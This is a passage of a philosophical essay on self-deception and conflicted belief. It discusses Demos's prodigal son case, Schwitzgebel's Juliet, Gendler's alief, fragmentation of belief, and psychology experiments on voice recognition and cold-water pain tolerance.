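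Demos considered two ways to explain how a mother could both believe and disbelieve the same thing about her son. The belief and the disbelief might occur at different times, or she might hold the agreeable belief consciously and have repressed the unpleasant one into the unconscious. Demos thought that neither explanation fitted the evidence, and Loxterkamp (1971), in *Self-Deception*, reports the two cases Demos relied on. In the first, the mother has a nagging doubt about her son, and both the doubt and the belief seem to be in her conscious mind at once. In the second, a man deceives himself about his attractiveness to women. When his friends confront him with his past failures, he confesses that he knew all along that he was no good.

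These cases are weaker than Demos thought. Nagging doubts tend to come and go, which fits the idea that the two attitudes alternate. As Loxterkamp points out, the mother may also have conflicting evidence about her son, and doubting that he is a fine boy doesn't amount to believing that he isn't. The man's confession is also weak evidence, because someone might say "I knew all along" after recovering a repressed thought, or with hindsight.

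The conclusion that there are two beliefs also depends on the definition of deception. Bruce imagines a boy who breaks his mother's antique vase while she is out. She comes home unsure whether it has survived, and he distracts her with some new curtains before she can check. He has deceived her, but she has not acquired a false belief, since she is no surer than before that the vase is intact. Bruce concludes that deceiving someone means keeping them from the truth, whether or not they come to believe something false. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, also traces the puzzle to an assumption about what "deceive" means.

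However, Bruce's definition makes lying to oneself look even more problematic. The deceiver knows the truth and the victim does not, so a person who was both would both know and not know the truth, which is a contradiction. Bruce therefore treats "self-deception" as a metaphor for something else that people do.

### Simple awareness and attention

Demos's own solution was to distinguish two levels of awareness. A person can simply be aware of something, or she can also notice it or attend to it. He thought, for example, that someone watching an absorbing film can have a headache the whole time but not notice it until the film ends. Similarly, the mother is aware that her son is no good, but she attends only to the belief that he is a fine boy. She may be distracted from the truth, or ignore it on purpose because she would rather not think about it.

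The distinction between being aware of something and noticing it is reasonable. Winkielman and Schooler (2011) also reject a simple division into conscious and unconscious. Some mental content is wholly unconscious, as in patients with damage to the visual cortex who can point to objects they do not consciously see. But people can also be conscious of something without noticing that they are. For example, a reader's mind can wander for half a page before the reader realises it. Demos's simple awareness seems closer to this middle state than to the unconscious.

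It is less clear that two levels make room for two contrary beliefs. Loxterkamp argues that Demos uses "aware" in two senses. If a friend warns a man that his orange shirt will clash with his blue trousers, he may answer "I'm aware of that", meaning that he knew it although he wasn't thinking about it. In the other sense, people are aware of a proposition when they have it in mind, whether or not they believe it. Someone can attend to the proposition that King Arthur led the Knights of the Round Table and have no opinion about it. So attending to a proposition doesn't include believing it. If it did, Demos's position would be weaker, because the mother's agreeable belief would be on the level of simple awareness as well as the higher one, and he thought the two beliefs could not exist together on the lower level.

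Demos could answer that the lower level is awareness without attention. The two beliefs would then be on different levels whenever the mother was dwelling on her son's good qualities. But sometimes she is adding up a bill and not thinking about either belief. If she still has both beliefs then, they coexist on the same level. If she doesn't, at least one must disappear whenever she does arithmetic, but standing beliefs don't do that. So a difference in level can't be what allows her to have both.

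If we grant that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs, inattention might still explain how they last. The mother may never consider the two together, as in Armstrong's untidy mind.

Even this explanation fits badly with the idea that she deceives herself on purpose. Loxterkamp argues that she must notice that something is false to intend to believe it, and that she must attend to a thought before she can deliberately ignore it. Demos's account therefore requires her to notice the truth to start deceiving herself, but she can succeed only if she doesn't notice it.

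### Ten days to live

Frederick Siegler replied to Demos in the early 1960s, denying that self-deceivers believe what they know to be false. In the example that Loxterkamp discusses, a man learns from his doctor that he will die of an incurable disease within ten days. At first he accepts this, makes funeral arrangements and writes his will. Then he becomes very anxious, mutters that he must live, and starts reading stories about miraculous cures. On the fifth day he announces that he will be cured, cancels the funeral and destroys the will, although the medical evidence has not changed.

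Siegler concludes that the man believed he was going to die and now believes he is not. He has talked himself into this, but nothing shows that he set out to acquire a belief he thought was false. His wish to live and his fear of dying explain why he finds the stories convincing. On this description, he has changed his mind for bad reasons, which is consistent with the exclusion claim.

Bruce thinks that no change to the details would make this a case in which the man believes both things. We could add that on the sixth day, while still insisting that he will live, he quietly writes to tell his daughter where he keeps the deeds to the house. The letter is good evidence that he believes he is dying, but it also makes us doubt that he really believes he will live. The on-balance view predicts this, since on that view evidence for one belief counts against the other.

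Suppose, though, that on the same afternoon he spends most of his savings on a holiday for next summer. People rarely pay that much to keep up a pretence. He might be desperate, or trying to give himself hope, but it would no longer be obvious that he had only one belief. Bruce is right about the original example but probably too confident that the same is true of every variation on it.

### Keeping the truth vague or unspoken

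David Pugmire agreed with Demos that self-deceivers hold two beliefs, but thought Demos was wrong about what they ignore. In his example, which Bruce quotes at length, a man has lost his third government job for alleged incompetence. He protects his self-respect by dwelling on his bad luck and unfair treatment in each job. At the back of his mind he realises he is incompetent, but he avoids recalling the particulars, such as the times he arrived late, the documents he misplaced and the warnings he received. Pugmire calls this keeping the unwelcome belief "abstract". If the man went over those memories properly, he would stop believing he was competent.

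This handles a nagging doubt better than Demos's account does. The official can be fully conscious of the thought that he is no good at his work, and get a sinking feeling from it, as long as the thought stays general. Pugmire insists that the man is avoiding the details of what he believes, not the evidence for it. Bruce replies that these details, such as late arrivals and lost documents, look very much like evidence. He also notes that remembering them could drive out the other belief only if the official saw that the two were incompatible.

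Pugmire's example also suggests an explanation that doesn't require two beliefs. If vivid memories incline people to believe things more strongly than vague ones do, then the official weakens his inclination to think himself incompetent by keeping his memories vague. He could then believe on balance that he is competent, while still having a doubt that he takes care not to strengthen.

In 1969 Herbert Fingarette argued that the hard question was how people could knowingly keep themselves ignorant, not how they could hold two incompatible beliefs, which had worried Demos and his critics. He thought having incompatible beliefs was at most mildly odd. His answer to the hard question was that becoming explicitly conscious of something is less like seeing it than like exercising a skill, which he called "spelling-out" and modelled on saying what one is doing. On his account, people leave most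 of what they do unsaid and need a special reason to spell any of it out. A self-deceiver has a stronger reason not to spell something out. The same reason keeps him from spelling out that he is avoiding it, since he couldn't describe the avoidance without mentioning what he was avoiding.

Bruce adopts much of this but insists that a person can be conscious of something without being explicitly conscious of it. Someone who never lies refrains *because* he has a rule against it only if he sometimes recognises a reason to lie. Similarly, a self-deceiver who avoids the truth because facing it would be painful must sometimes be conscious of a reason to face it, and therefore of the truth. If all consciousness were explicit, he would be both conscious and not conscious of the truth.

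So Bruce needs levels too, and he says Demos's account of them was partly right. But he uses them to explain how people avoid a truth they know, and he thinks they don't also believe the opposite. He imagines a husband who insists that his wife is faithful, avoids places where he might find her with her lover, and makes embarrassing speeches about how much he trusts her. Bruce thinks this man knows about the affair and only pretends to believe she is faithful. A man who had no idea would not know which places to avoid.

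He also quotes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. In 1944 a friend warned Speer never to visit a particular concentration camp in Upper Silesia. Speer asked nobody about it because, by his own account, he did not want to know what was happening there. He could have avoided asking without believing that the camp was harmless, so a person can make an effort to avoid a truth without also believing the opposite.

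Pretence is a less convincing description when there is no audience. If the husband also felt calm when his wife was late, and turned down a job abroad because he was looking forward to their old age together, he would act and feel much as a man who trusted his wife would. On a dispositional theory, such extensive pretence would be hard to distinguish from belief.

The two levels might also be a person's beliefs and their beliefs about those beliefs. Hilpinen, in *Some Remarks on Self-Deception*, describes the view of the psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur that a self-deceiver believes both *p* and not-*p* but does not believe that he has one of these beliefs. Hilpinen contrasts this with a simpler possibility. The mother might believe that her son is no good and also believe, wrongly, that she does *not* believe it. She would then be mistaken about herself but have only one view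 of her son. This would explain why she sincerely says that she doesn't believe the stories about him, but not why she would lend him her savings.

### Does the self-deceiver see the conflict?

Bruce thinks that Demos appealed to attention to explain why the mother fails to see that her two beliefs are incompatible. This is hard to accept for pairs that Bruce calls "flagrantly inconsistent", such as "he is going to die within ten days" and "he is not". He also has an objection about how self-deceivers behave, which applies to any pair of claims.

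People who had two incompatible beliefs without noticing the conflict would presumably assert and defend each of them when it came up. A self-deceiver asserts one and refuses to assert the other. He agrees that they can't both be true, takes an argument for one as an argument against the other, and tries to explain away any evidence for the claim he dislikes. Bruce concludes that self-deceivers must appreciate the incompatibility, and so cannot have both beliefs.

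Bruce argues that nobody can hold two beliefs while appreciating that they are incompatible. He asks the reader to imagine a man who argues well for one claim and, an hour later, equally well for another that is incompatible with it. If the man was not lying, did not misspeak, understood what he was saying and has not changed his mind, he must believe both claims. But if it turned out that he had seen the conflict all along, Bruce thinks people would conclude that he had been insincere after all, or had changed his mind.

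They probably would, but "appreciating" the conflict can mean either recognising that evidence for one claim is evidence against the other, or having one's confidence shift to match. Bruce's comparison with a turning wheel requires the shift, while the self-deceiver's behaviour is evidence only of the recognition. When the mother hears that her son's school has expelled him, she starts blaming the headmaster because she sees at once that the expulsion counts against her son's being a fine boy, but her good opinion of him may not weaken at all.

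So Bruce has weakened Demos's explanation of how she could have both beliefs. If she connects the two claims often enough to argue about them, inattention can't be what keeps them apart. But he has not shown that she lacks either belief.

### One sum

According to the on-balance view, a person believes whatever her inclinations favour overall. This debate largely leaves aside whether the inclinations she isn't attending to count towards that balance.

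Suppose the two attitudes do exist at different levels of consciousness. Let the mother's inclinations to accept that her son is a fine boy have a total strength of 7, and her inclinations to reject it a total of 6. Inclinations she is not attending to might count fully towards the sum, or count for less. In the table, "his good side" stands for everything that inclines her to accept the claim, and "his bad side" for everything that inclines her to reject it. The threshold is 2, as before.

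| What she is attending to | Unattended inclinations count in full | They count half | They count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| His good side | 1: neither | 4: believes | 7: believes |
| His bad side | 1: neither | −2.5: disbelieves | −6: disbelieves |
| Something else | 1: neither | 0.5: neither | 0: neither |

She never has both attitudes at once, because each cell contains a single number. In the last two columns, where attention makes a difference, she believes that he is a fine boy while thinking about his good side and disbelieves it while thinking about his bad side. Demos rejected this alternation between belief and disbelief. The bottom row is odd too, because under the same two rules she has no attitude to the claim whenever she is thinking about something else. A theory of standing beliefs should probably count every inclination in full, and then levels of awareness make no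 difference to what she believes.

If her totals were 7 and 3, she would believe that her son is a fine boy but also have an inclination to think otherwise, which she would mostly ignore. The phrase "a belief and a nagging doubt" describes her state well.

### Two sums and one believer

Now suppose that the unattended inclinations have their own sum. The inclinations the mother attends to might total 7 for her son's being a fine boy and 1 against, while those she ignores might total 1 for and 6 against. The two balances are 6 and −5, so she believes the claim on the first balance and disbelieves it on the second. The proof of the exclusion claim does not apply here, just as it did not apply to the skater when her speech and movement had separate totals.

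But two neighbours who disagree about the boy also have two balances between them, and nobody would conclude that someone both believes and disbelieves that he is a fine boy. So we need a reason to say that both of the mother's balances belong to *her*.

The answer depends on how the mind is divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes several proposals. Amélie Rorty thought that the deceiving part of a self-deceiver could be a fairly independent agent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. David Pears gave it less independence but still made it a separate centre of agency. Donald Davidson required only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. The closer the parts come to being separate agents, the more natural it is to say that one part of the self-deceiver believes the claim and another part disbelieves it. Showing that the self-deceiver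 as a whole does both would take a further argument.

Bruce's discussion of Sigmund Freud suggests how such an argument might go. Freud thought that the real trouble with one of his patients, a governess, was that she was in love with her employer. When he told her this she agreed, and he asked why she hadn't told him. She said she hadn't known, "or rather, I didn't want to know". Freud later described a censor in the mind that keeps such thoughts out of consciousness. Bruce replies that the patient can recover a thought the censor holds back, so it is still in her own memory, and the knowledge is hers and not just the censor's.

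The mother's two balances might both be hers because they draw on the same memories of her son and serve the same wishes, such as for him to do well and for her to keep her savings. The ignored balance also affects what she does. For example, she hides her purse when he visits and changes the subject when someone mentions the police. But the more the two balances share and the more they affect each other, the harder it is to see why they don't combine into one.

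This difficulty doesn't rule out two balances, because one can influence the other without being added to it. The mother's low opinion of her son might make her avoid certain conversations yet leave her as confident as ever when she praises him. To test for two balances, suppose she learns that he found a wallet full of money and returned it. If she has only one, the news should make her both prouder of him and more relaxed about her purse. If she praises him more warmly than ever but goes on hiding the purse as before, that would be some evidence that she has two.

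Philosophers disagree about whether explaining self-deception requires dividing the mind in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that theories of self-deception should avoid speculative divisions that ordinary behaviour doesn't already require. In *Depth psychology and self-deception*, Lockie (2003) disagrees, arguing that only an unconscious with parts can remove the paradoxes and that accounts based on attention fail.

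Whoever is right, attention is a poor guide to where the boundary would lie. A driver deep in conversation still brakes when a ball rolls into the road, so things people aren't attending to can affect the same decisions as things they are. And two balances could remain separate even if a person attended to both, as the skater may be doing when she repeats that the ice is thin while walking on it.

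Placing the two attitudes at different levels of consciousness is therefore not enough to make joint belief and disbelief possible. If the mother's inclinations form a single balance, she has a belief with a doubt, wavers, or has no settled view. If they form two balances, she can both believe and disbelieve, but only because the balances are separate, whichever of them she is conscious of. Accepting this also changes the on-balance view, because believing something would then mean only that some group of a person's inclinations favours it, rather than that her inclinations favour it on balance.

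## Does a conflicted person believe both things, one or neither?

Unlike the mother of the prodigal son, who avoids thinking about what she would rather not know, Schwitzgebel's Juliet need not be avoiding anything. She is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term, the students who look brighter to her are never black. A clever remark surprises her more from a black student, although her black students make such remarks as often as the others. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

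Suppose Juliet next marks a black student's essay arguing that all races are equally intelligent. In Schwitzgebel's version of this case, she agrees with the conclusion but undervalues the essay. Her judgment and her bias are at work at the same moment, which is awkward for Darrell Rowbottom's suggestion that the beliefs of people like Juliet shift with the context. Schwitzgebel also asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, which is hard to say if her belief depends on the context.

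All the accounts below are compatible with Juliet giving a low mark to an essay she agrees with. They differ more over why she gives it and what would lead her to give a fairer one.

### Neither: in-between believing

Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equal or that she doesn't. He calls this in-between believing, and compares her to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to be unstable after a print job. Whether to call it stable depends on what someone wants to use it for, and the most careful answer is to explain when it is likely to crash. Similarly, Juliet's opponent in a debate can say that she believes the races are equal, and a black student advising another about her class can say that she doesn't. A fuller description would cover what she argues, what surprises her and how she marks students' work.

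Being in between differs from being near the middle of a scale. On the net-resultant model, a person always has a definite attitude. If Juliet's inclinations for and against *p* are equally strong, she is withholding judgment, a description that fits her no better than it fitted the skater. If her inclinations for *p* are much stronger, she believes it, and the description leaves out her marking. Schwitzgebel thinks people can fall short of believing something in many ways, which is one reason he finds a single number for their confidence inadequate. Two people could each have half the dispositions of a typical believer but share none of them.

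He also does not mean that Juliet both believes *p* and does not believe it. He prefers a logic that doesn't require every statement to be true or false. For people who insist on that requirement, he offers a version of his view on which it is false that Juliet believes *p* and false that she believes not-*p*, but true that she in-between believes each.

We can predict what Juliet will do with the essay from the detailed description, but not from the label "in-between". The description includes how she has treated similar essays, so we can expect her to agree with this one and mark it too low. It helps less with unfamiliar situations, such as judging a chess tournament, because Schwitzgebel doesn't expect people's dispositions to divide in any one way.

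Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that the label groups together people whose minds are working quite differently. They take their examples from Schwitzgebel's own papers. One person can no longer recall that an old friend's name was Konstantin, but would pick it out from a list. Moore and Botterill think the name is still in memory but hard to retrieve. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, and they think he has two conflicting beliefs. Ben reads in an email that a bridge is closed and drives towards it the next morning. They think his new belief has failed to override either an old belief or a habit. If we say only that each person partly fits a pattern, we miss these differences.

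Schwitzgebel can answer that their dispositions differ too. For example, a list of names would help Konstantin's friend but not Antonio. He could add that he isn't trying to explain why people have the dispositions they have, just as someone who calls a computer unstable hasn't said which part is faulty. These answers seem right, but they mean he may need someone else's theory of what is going on in Juliet's mind to predict what she will do in a new situation.

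### Do beliefs have stereotypes at all?

Juliet can be in between believing *p* and not believing it only if believing *p* has a pattern that she partly matches. Moore and Botterill deny that most beliefs have such a pattern. Schwitzgebel can treat believers with unusual desires as exceptions, such as the rescue diver who heads for the thinnest ice. Moore and Botterill think these supposed exceptions are typical, and philosophers overlook this because they keep using the same few examples.

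A usual example is the belief that it is raining, which has a standard effect because most people want to stay dry. The belief that it is half past six in the morning has no standard effect. It makes one person leap out of bed and another go back to sleep, and it would affect a soldier on a battlefield differently. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has little to do with what most people want. The only obvious disposition that goes with it is to say so when asked, and only people who want to be informative have that disposition. Moore and Botterill say Schwitzgebel's approach is like specifying the distance between two places by how long the journey takes with different kinds of transport.

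The objection is a little unfair about Napoleon. Someone with this belief would also be surprised to find a plaque on a house in Paris saying that he had died there, and would conclude that the plaque was wrong. The belief about the time is harder. To write out its pattern, one would have to work out from each person's desires and circumstances what she would do *given that she thought it was half past six*, so one would be using the content of the belief to generate the list. Schwitzgebel's account can mention other mental states, but this does make the stereotype look less fundamental. The objection is weaker in Juliet's case, because most people have fairly definite expectations about how someone who thinks the races are equally intelligent will treat her students, and Juliet doesn't meet them.

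### One: belief and alief

Some philosophers would say Juliet has only one of the two beliefs. David Hunter's account suggests that she believes black people to be less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, much as a smoker may disown his desire for a cigarette. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose, he would lean towards attributing this belief to her, because it fits her daily behaviour better. But it would be very odd for Juliet to say, "I believe that, but it's false." The account also leaves out everything she concludes when she thinks carefully.

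Tamar Gendler gives the opposite answer, that Juliet believes *p* and her biased reactions come from something other than belief. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) introduces the idea with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who walk onto it must believe it will hold them, or they would stay off. Yet some of them feel dizzy and clutch the side. Gendler says they *alieve* something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

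An alief combines a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act. Association links the three, so something in the person's surroundings or thoughts can trigger them all together. For a visitor to the Skywalk, these are the look of a cliff edge, fear and an urge to step back. In the 2007 draft of *Alief and Belief*, Gendler says that alief activates behaviour directly, without needing to combine with a desire.

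Gendler uses an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues to show that alieving something is different from accepting it. The experimenter poured sugar from one container into two empty bottles while the participant watched. The participant then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". When the experimenter sweetened a cup of Kool-Aid from each bottle, participants were quite reluctant to drink the one with sugar from the "not poison" bottle, even though they knew the bottle contained sugar and had labeled it as not containing cyanide. Gendler concludes that people can alieve something without regarding it as true in any way, even in imagination.

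If she is right, aliefs don't belong in the sum of a person's inclinations to believe, because they aren't inclinations to accept anything. Juliet's reactions would then not weaken her belief in equality, however strong they were.

On this account, the student's name or face sets off the reaction that lowers the mark, so Juliet should mark more fairly if she doesn't know who wrote the essay. New habits might help more than rereading the research on intelligence, which should make little difference because she already accepts its conclusion.

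Schwitzgebel thinks this separates belief from habit too sharply. Habits can respond to evidence, since when he starts using a different car park, he soon walks towards it without thinking. He also cites Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported in 2009 that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically with extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Juliet's considered judgment may not respond to evidence especially well, because it is tied to her politics. Her bias also includes more than feelings and urges, because she draws conclusions, for example that an essay is weak or that an applicant isn't the most capable. Schwitzgebel thinks this distinguishes her from someone who trembles on a glass floor. He agrees that the trembling person believes the floor is solid, because the trembling is only a narrow departure from the pattern.

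A defender of alief could say that Juliet's conclusions are beliefs about individuals only. Her alief affects how she reads the essay, so she wrongly comes to believe that it is weak. She could make the same mistake about fifty essays without believing anything about race in general. That is a good reply when she has a particular student in mind. It is less convincing if she expects a poor interview after hearing only that a black candidate has applied for a job, because she then seems to be relying on a generalisation.

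Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2013) keeps alief as a real category but uses it to explain less than Gendler does. She thinks the right analysis depends on the case, so a person with a phobia of heights may need a different description from someone who merely hesitates on the glass of the Skywalk. This seems sensible, and it would allow Gendler to be right about the Skywalk even if Schwitzgebel is right about Juliet. Gendler denies that her examples are cases of in-between believing.

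### One of each: commitment and disposition

Another possibility is that "belief" covers two kinds of attitude, and Juliet has one of each. In *Self-knowledge and commitments*, Coliva (2009) argues that philosophers need to recognise commitments as a further category of attitude. According to Coliva (2019), ascribing a commitment to oneself can help create it. Someone who thinks a question over and concludes "I intend to go" may be forming the intention by saying so, rather than reporting one she already had.

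If belief works like this too, then when Juliet concludes that she believes *p*, she commits herself to defending *p* and living up to it. But many of her dispositions are those of someone who believes not-*p*, so she believes *p* as a commitment and not-*p* as a disposition.

Juliet's commitment needn't change the first mark she gives the essay. It matters more when a colleague shows her that she has been marking black students too harshly. She should then regard the harsh marking as her own failure and mark the essay again, whereas someone with the same bias but no such commitment might not care.

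But Juliet is also disposed to feel ashamed and to mark the essay again. If being committed to *p* is only being disposed to correct herself when she falls short of it, then she has conflicting dispositions, as Schwitzgebel said, rather than two kinds of belief.

One can reply that a commitment, like a promise, concerns what a person owes as well as what she will do. A man who promises to feed a neighbour's cat and then forgets has still made the promise. Similarly, Juliet could remain committed to *p* on days when she makes no effort to live up to it. This preserves the distinction, but it makes her commitments a much less reliable guide to what she will do than to what we can hold her to. Contradictory commitments also seem possible, since people sometimes make conflicting promises.

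### Both: two stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people like Juliet have both beliefs. On their view, she has stored two representations in separate parts of memory, one that the races are equal and another that they are not. She uses the egalitarian one when she speaks and plans, and the racist one influences her quicker, less reflective behaviour.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would expect the same low mark that Gendler would. But a stored belief, unlike an alief, can serve as a premise. If Juliet hears that a team of black students has entered a quiz, her racist belief should lead her to infer that the team will probably lose, even if she has no habits or feelings about quiz teams. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that people feel uncomfortable when something brings two inconsistent beliefs to mind, and that they relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest.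 The essay might bring Juliet's inconsistent beliefs to mind, and she might then be unusually severe about a colleague's prejudice. They give the same kind of explanation for another of Schwitzgebel's characters, a mother who half suspects that her son smokes marijuana and condemns a friend whose child does.

If disbelief is more than belief in the negation, Juliet may believe both that the races are equal and that they are not, without *disbelieving* that they are equal, since she feels no urge to reject that claim when she hears it.

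Schwitzgebel objects that having a representation isn't enough for belief, since the early stages of vision involve representations that nobody believes. So representationalists usually require a belief to have broader connections with the rest of the mind, and each of Juliet's representations has only some of them. He concludes that she is in between on their theory too. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he adds that representationalists have trouble specifying which representations have the relevant effects. Juliet might give the essay the same low mark whether she had stored something about black people's intelligence, about black students' essays or about this one student.

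Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that response times can help distinguish these possibilities, as in their example of the planets. The point about connections is harder to answer, and some representationalists largely accept it. Moore and Botterill say that possessing a representation doesn't settle what someone really believes, and that the answer can be vague. They discuss another of Schwitzgebel's versions of Juliet, in which she insists that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to conventional white beauty. They give this Juliet one belief, along with an informational state that affects her unconsciously. So a representationalist doesn't have to say Juliet has two contradictory beliefs.

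### Both: separate bodies of belief

The idea that a person's beliefs come in separate bodies is called fragmentation, and it doesn't depend on stored representations. David Lewis gave an example in 1982. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton and a nearby railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker and Andy Egan have defended related views. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose describing people by what information is available to them for which purposes, rather than simply by what information they have.

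A description of this kind for Juliet might begin as follows.

| What Juliet is doing | Information guiding her |
|---|---|
| Arguing about race and intelligence | The races are equally intelligent |
| Deciding whether the essay's conclusion is true | The races are equally intelligent |
| Deciding how clever the essay is | Black people are less intelligent |
| Guessing which new students are bright | Black people are less intelligent |

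The table predicts that she will agree with the essay and mark it too low, because agreeing and marking are different tasks. It also avoids the problem about the lawn, because it describes what would guide her in each task and so remains true of her while she is doing none of them.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that fragmentation without stored representations only restates what people do. A table with enough rows could indeed fit anybody, so a fragmentation theorist needs to show that some of the rows change together. Suppose Juliet teaches several brilliant black students in one term, and this improves her marking, her judgment of job applicants and her expectations of cashiers. It would then be reasonable to think that one body of belief had been guiding all three. If she had to unlearn each bias separately, it would be more natural to say she had several bad habits.

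Lewis corrected his mistake once he put his beliefs about the street and the railway together, but Juliet's reactions may keep conflicting with her judgment even when she knows that they do. So her fragments aren't separate just because she has never compared them. Perhaps she can know that she has the racist belief without being able to access and revise it, as someone can know that he has a bad accent without being able to lose it. This would need an explanation, such as a division between memory stores.

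### What would an interpreter say?

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a person has the beliefs that best make sense of her behaviour. An interpreter starts by assuming that Juliet is mostly consistent and acts sensibly given her beliefs and desires. Suppose he knows that she wants to give every essay the mark it deserves. If he thinks she believes *p*, he will expect her to approach this essay like any other, and if he thinks she believes not-*p*, he will expect her to doubt that it can be very good. If he thinks she believes both, he won't know which to expect, but he can explain whatever she does afterwards. If interpreters ascribed contradictory beliefs freely, ascribing beliefs would no longer help anyone predict or understand people.

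So the interpreter will first look for a consistent description. He might say that Juliet believes *p* but reads some essays carelessly, and that the low mark was a lapse. Or he might suggest that she thinks the races are equal in ability but supposes that her black students went to worse schools. Juliet would deny supposing this, though, and it wouldn't explain why she expects less wit from a black cashier.

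Juliet's low marks are so regular that it is hard to call them lapses. Her students can predict her better than an interpreter who ignores the regularity, while her opponents in debates do better to rely on what she says. *How Beliefs are like Colors*, a dissertation that defends a related view, explains belief as living in a pattern that an actual attributor identifies with taking the world to be some way. Her students and her opponents may identify different patterns, and it would be strange if what she believed depended on which of them we asked.

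An interpretationist can reply that both patterns exist, whether or not anyone notices them, and that Juliet fits each only partly. Schwitzgebel says that Dennett himself emphasised this possibility. Another reply uses Davidson's boundary between conflicting attitudes, which allows a mostly consistent person to have some inconsistent beliefs. If the interpreter knows when each of Juliet's beliefs affects her, ascribing both is informative again. But he is then relying on knowing when she acts in each way, and it is not obvious that calling the two patterns "beliefs" helps him any further.

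### What is left to disagree about?

Some of these disagreements are about how Juliet's mind works. If her bias comes from an alief, it should consist mainly of reactions to the people and things that trigger it. If it comes from a stored belief, she should also be able to use that belief as a premise in reasoning about new situations. A single state may lie behind her marking, her hiring and her conversations with cashiers, or she may have a separate habit for each. Crane and Farkas (2022) point out in *The Limits of the Doxastic* that the in-between, fragmentation and alief accounts all assume that some psychological structure explains the gap between what people profess and what they do. Schwitzgebel and the representationalists still disagree about whether anything stored in Juliet's mind could determine what she believes when her dispositions do not.

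Other disagreements are only about the word "belief". Suppose everybody agreed that Juliet had a lasting unconscious representation of black people as less intelligent, that it affected her marking, and that she couldn't change it by reflection. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call this a belief and Moore and Botterill might call it an informational state, but they could still agree about everything she would do. Similarly, two philosophers may agree about Juliet even if one says that she believes *p* as a commitment and the other says that she judges that *p* without fully believing it.

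Schwitzgebel admits that his dispute with people who say that Juliet simply believes *p* is partly terminological, but he worries that their way of talking makes people complacent, as though they had nothing left to correct once they reached the right judgment about race. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he proposes choosing between accounts of belief on practical grounds when the facts leave the choice open. *Not Expressivist Enough* goes further and argues that some disagreements about what a person believes are normative, not factual. A black student may say that Juliet doesn't really believe the races are equal, while a friend insists that she does. They could agree about how she argues and how she marks, and still disagree about how much credit she deserves for her opinions.

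## What do experiments on conflicted people show?

Juliet is fictional, so Schwitzgebel could decide how she marked her students. Psychologists who study real people have to infer what someone believes from what she says, how quickly she answers and how her body reacts. When these signs conflict, she may have two opposed beliefs, or one belief and a weaker inclination the other way. She may also have only one belief, with the conflicting sign caused by something other than a belief or an inclination to believe. Slow answers and sweaty palms are compatible with all three possibilities. A more informative test is whether she draws conclusions from the claim she denies, since a belief, unlike a mere reaction, can serve as a premise in new reasoning.

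### Failing to recognise one's own voice

In the late 1970s, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim set out to show that self-deception happens. In their view, a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They played people recordings of voices and measured physical responses, such as changes in the skin's electrical properties due to sweating. Some people said their own voice was someone else's, but their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise themselves.

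Gur and Sackeim took what these people said as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of the other. Mele doubts that the skin response is evidence of a belief. Hearing her own voice might be enough to trigger a reaction in a person's body without being enough for her to form even an unconscious belief about whose voice it is. He also cites a 1983 follow-up in which Douglas and Gibbins got similar results with acquaintances' voices. The response may therefore show only that a voice is familiar, and a person can think without contradiction that a voice is familiar and not her own.

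The voice study therefore gives little support to the view that people hold two contradictory beliefs, and not much to the view that they have an outweighed inclination. In a better test, each speaker, including the listener, would name a favourite food beforehand, and the listener would then guess which food goes with which voice. If she said that her own voice was a stranger's but matched it with her own favourite food, and did this more often than with real strangers' voices, she would be using the information that the voice was hers. The test should also measure her confidence, because if she only had an outweighed inclination to think the voice was hers, she should be less sure when she denied that it was hers than when she correctly said the same of a stranger's.

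### An arm in cold water

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky looked for evidence of the second belief in people's behavior. In their 1984 study, volunteers held a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it. The experimenters then told some that a healthy heart goes with a higher tolerance of pain, and others that it goes with a lower tolerance. When the volunteers repeated the test, many changed how long they kept their arms in the water, in the direction that would suggest a healthy heart. Since the two groups shifted in opposite directions, getting used to the cold can't explain the result.

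Most of the volunteers denied that they had tried to change their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they had not tried, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had.

Mele accepts that many of the volunteers did try and that most of the denials were sincere, but he doesn't think the second belief explains anything. To act as they did, they needed to want a healthy heart and to believe that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one, but they didn't need to believe that they were trying to produce the sign. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She need not have a hidden belief about her real reason, unless people always know at some level why they act.

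Quattrone and Tversky suggested how the volunteers could have missed what they were doing. Most people think they can't control how much pain they can stand, so a volunteer could easily assume that the change had happened on its own. Mele adds that the volunteer's wish for good news might have kept this thought in her mind and drawn her attention away from signs that she was making an effort.

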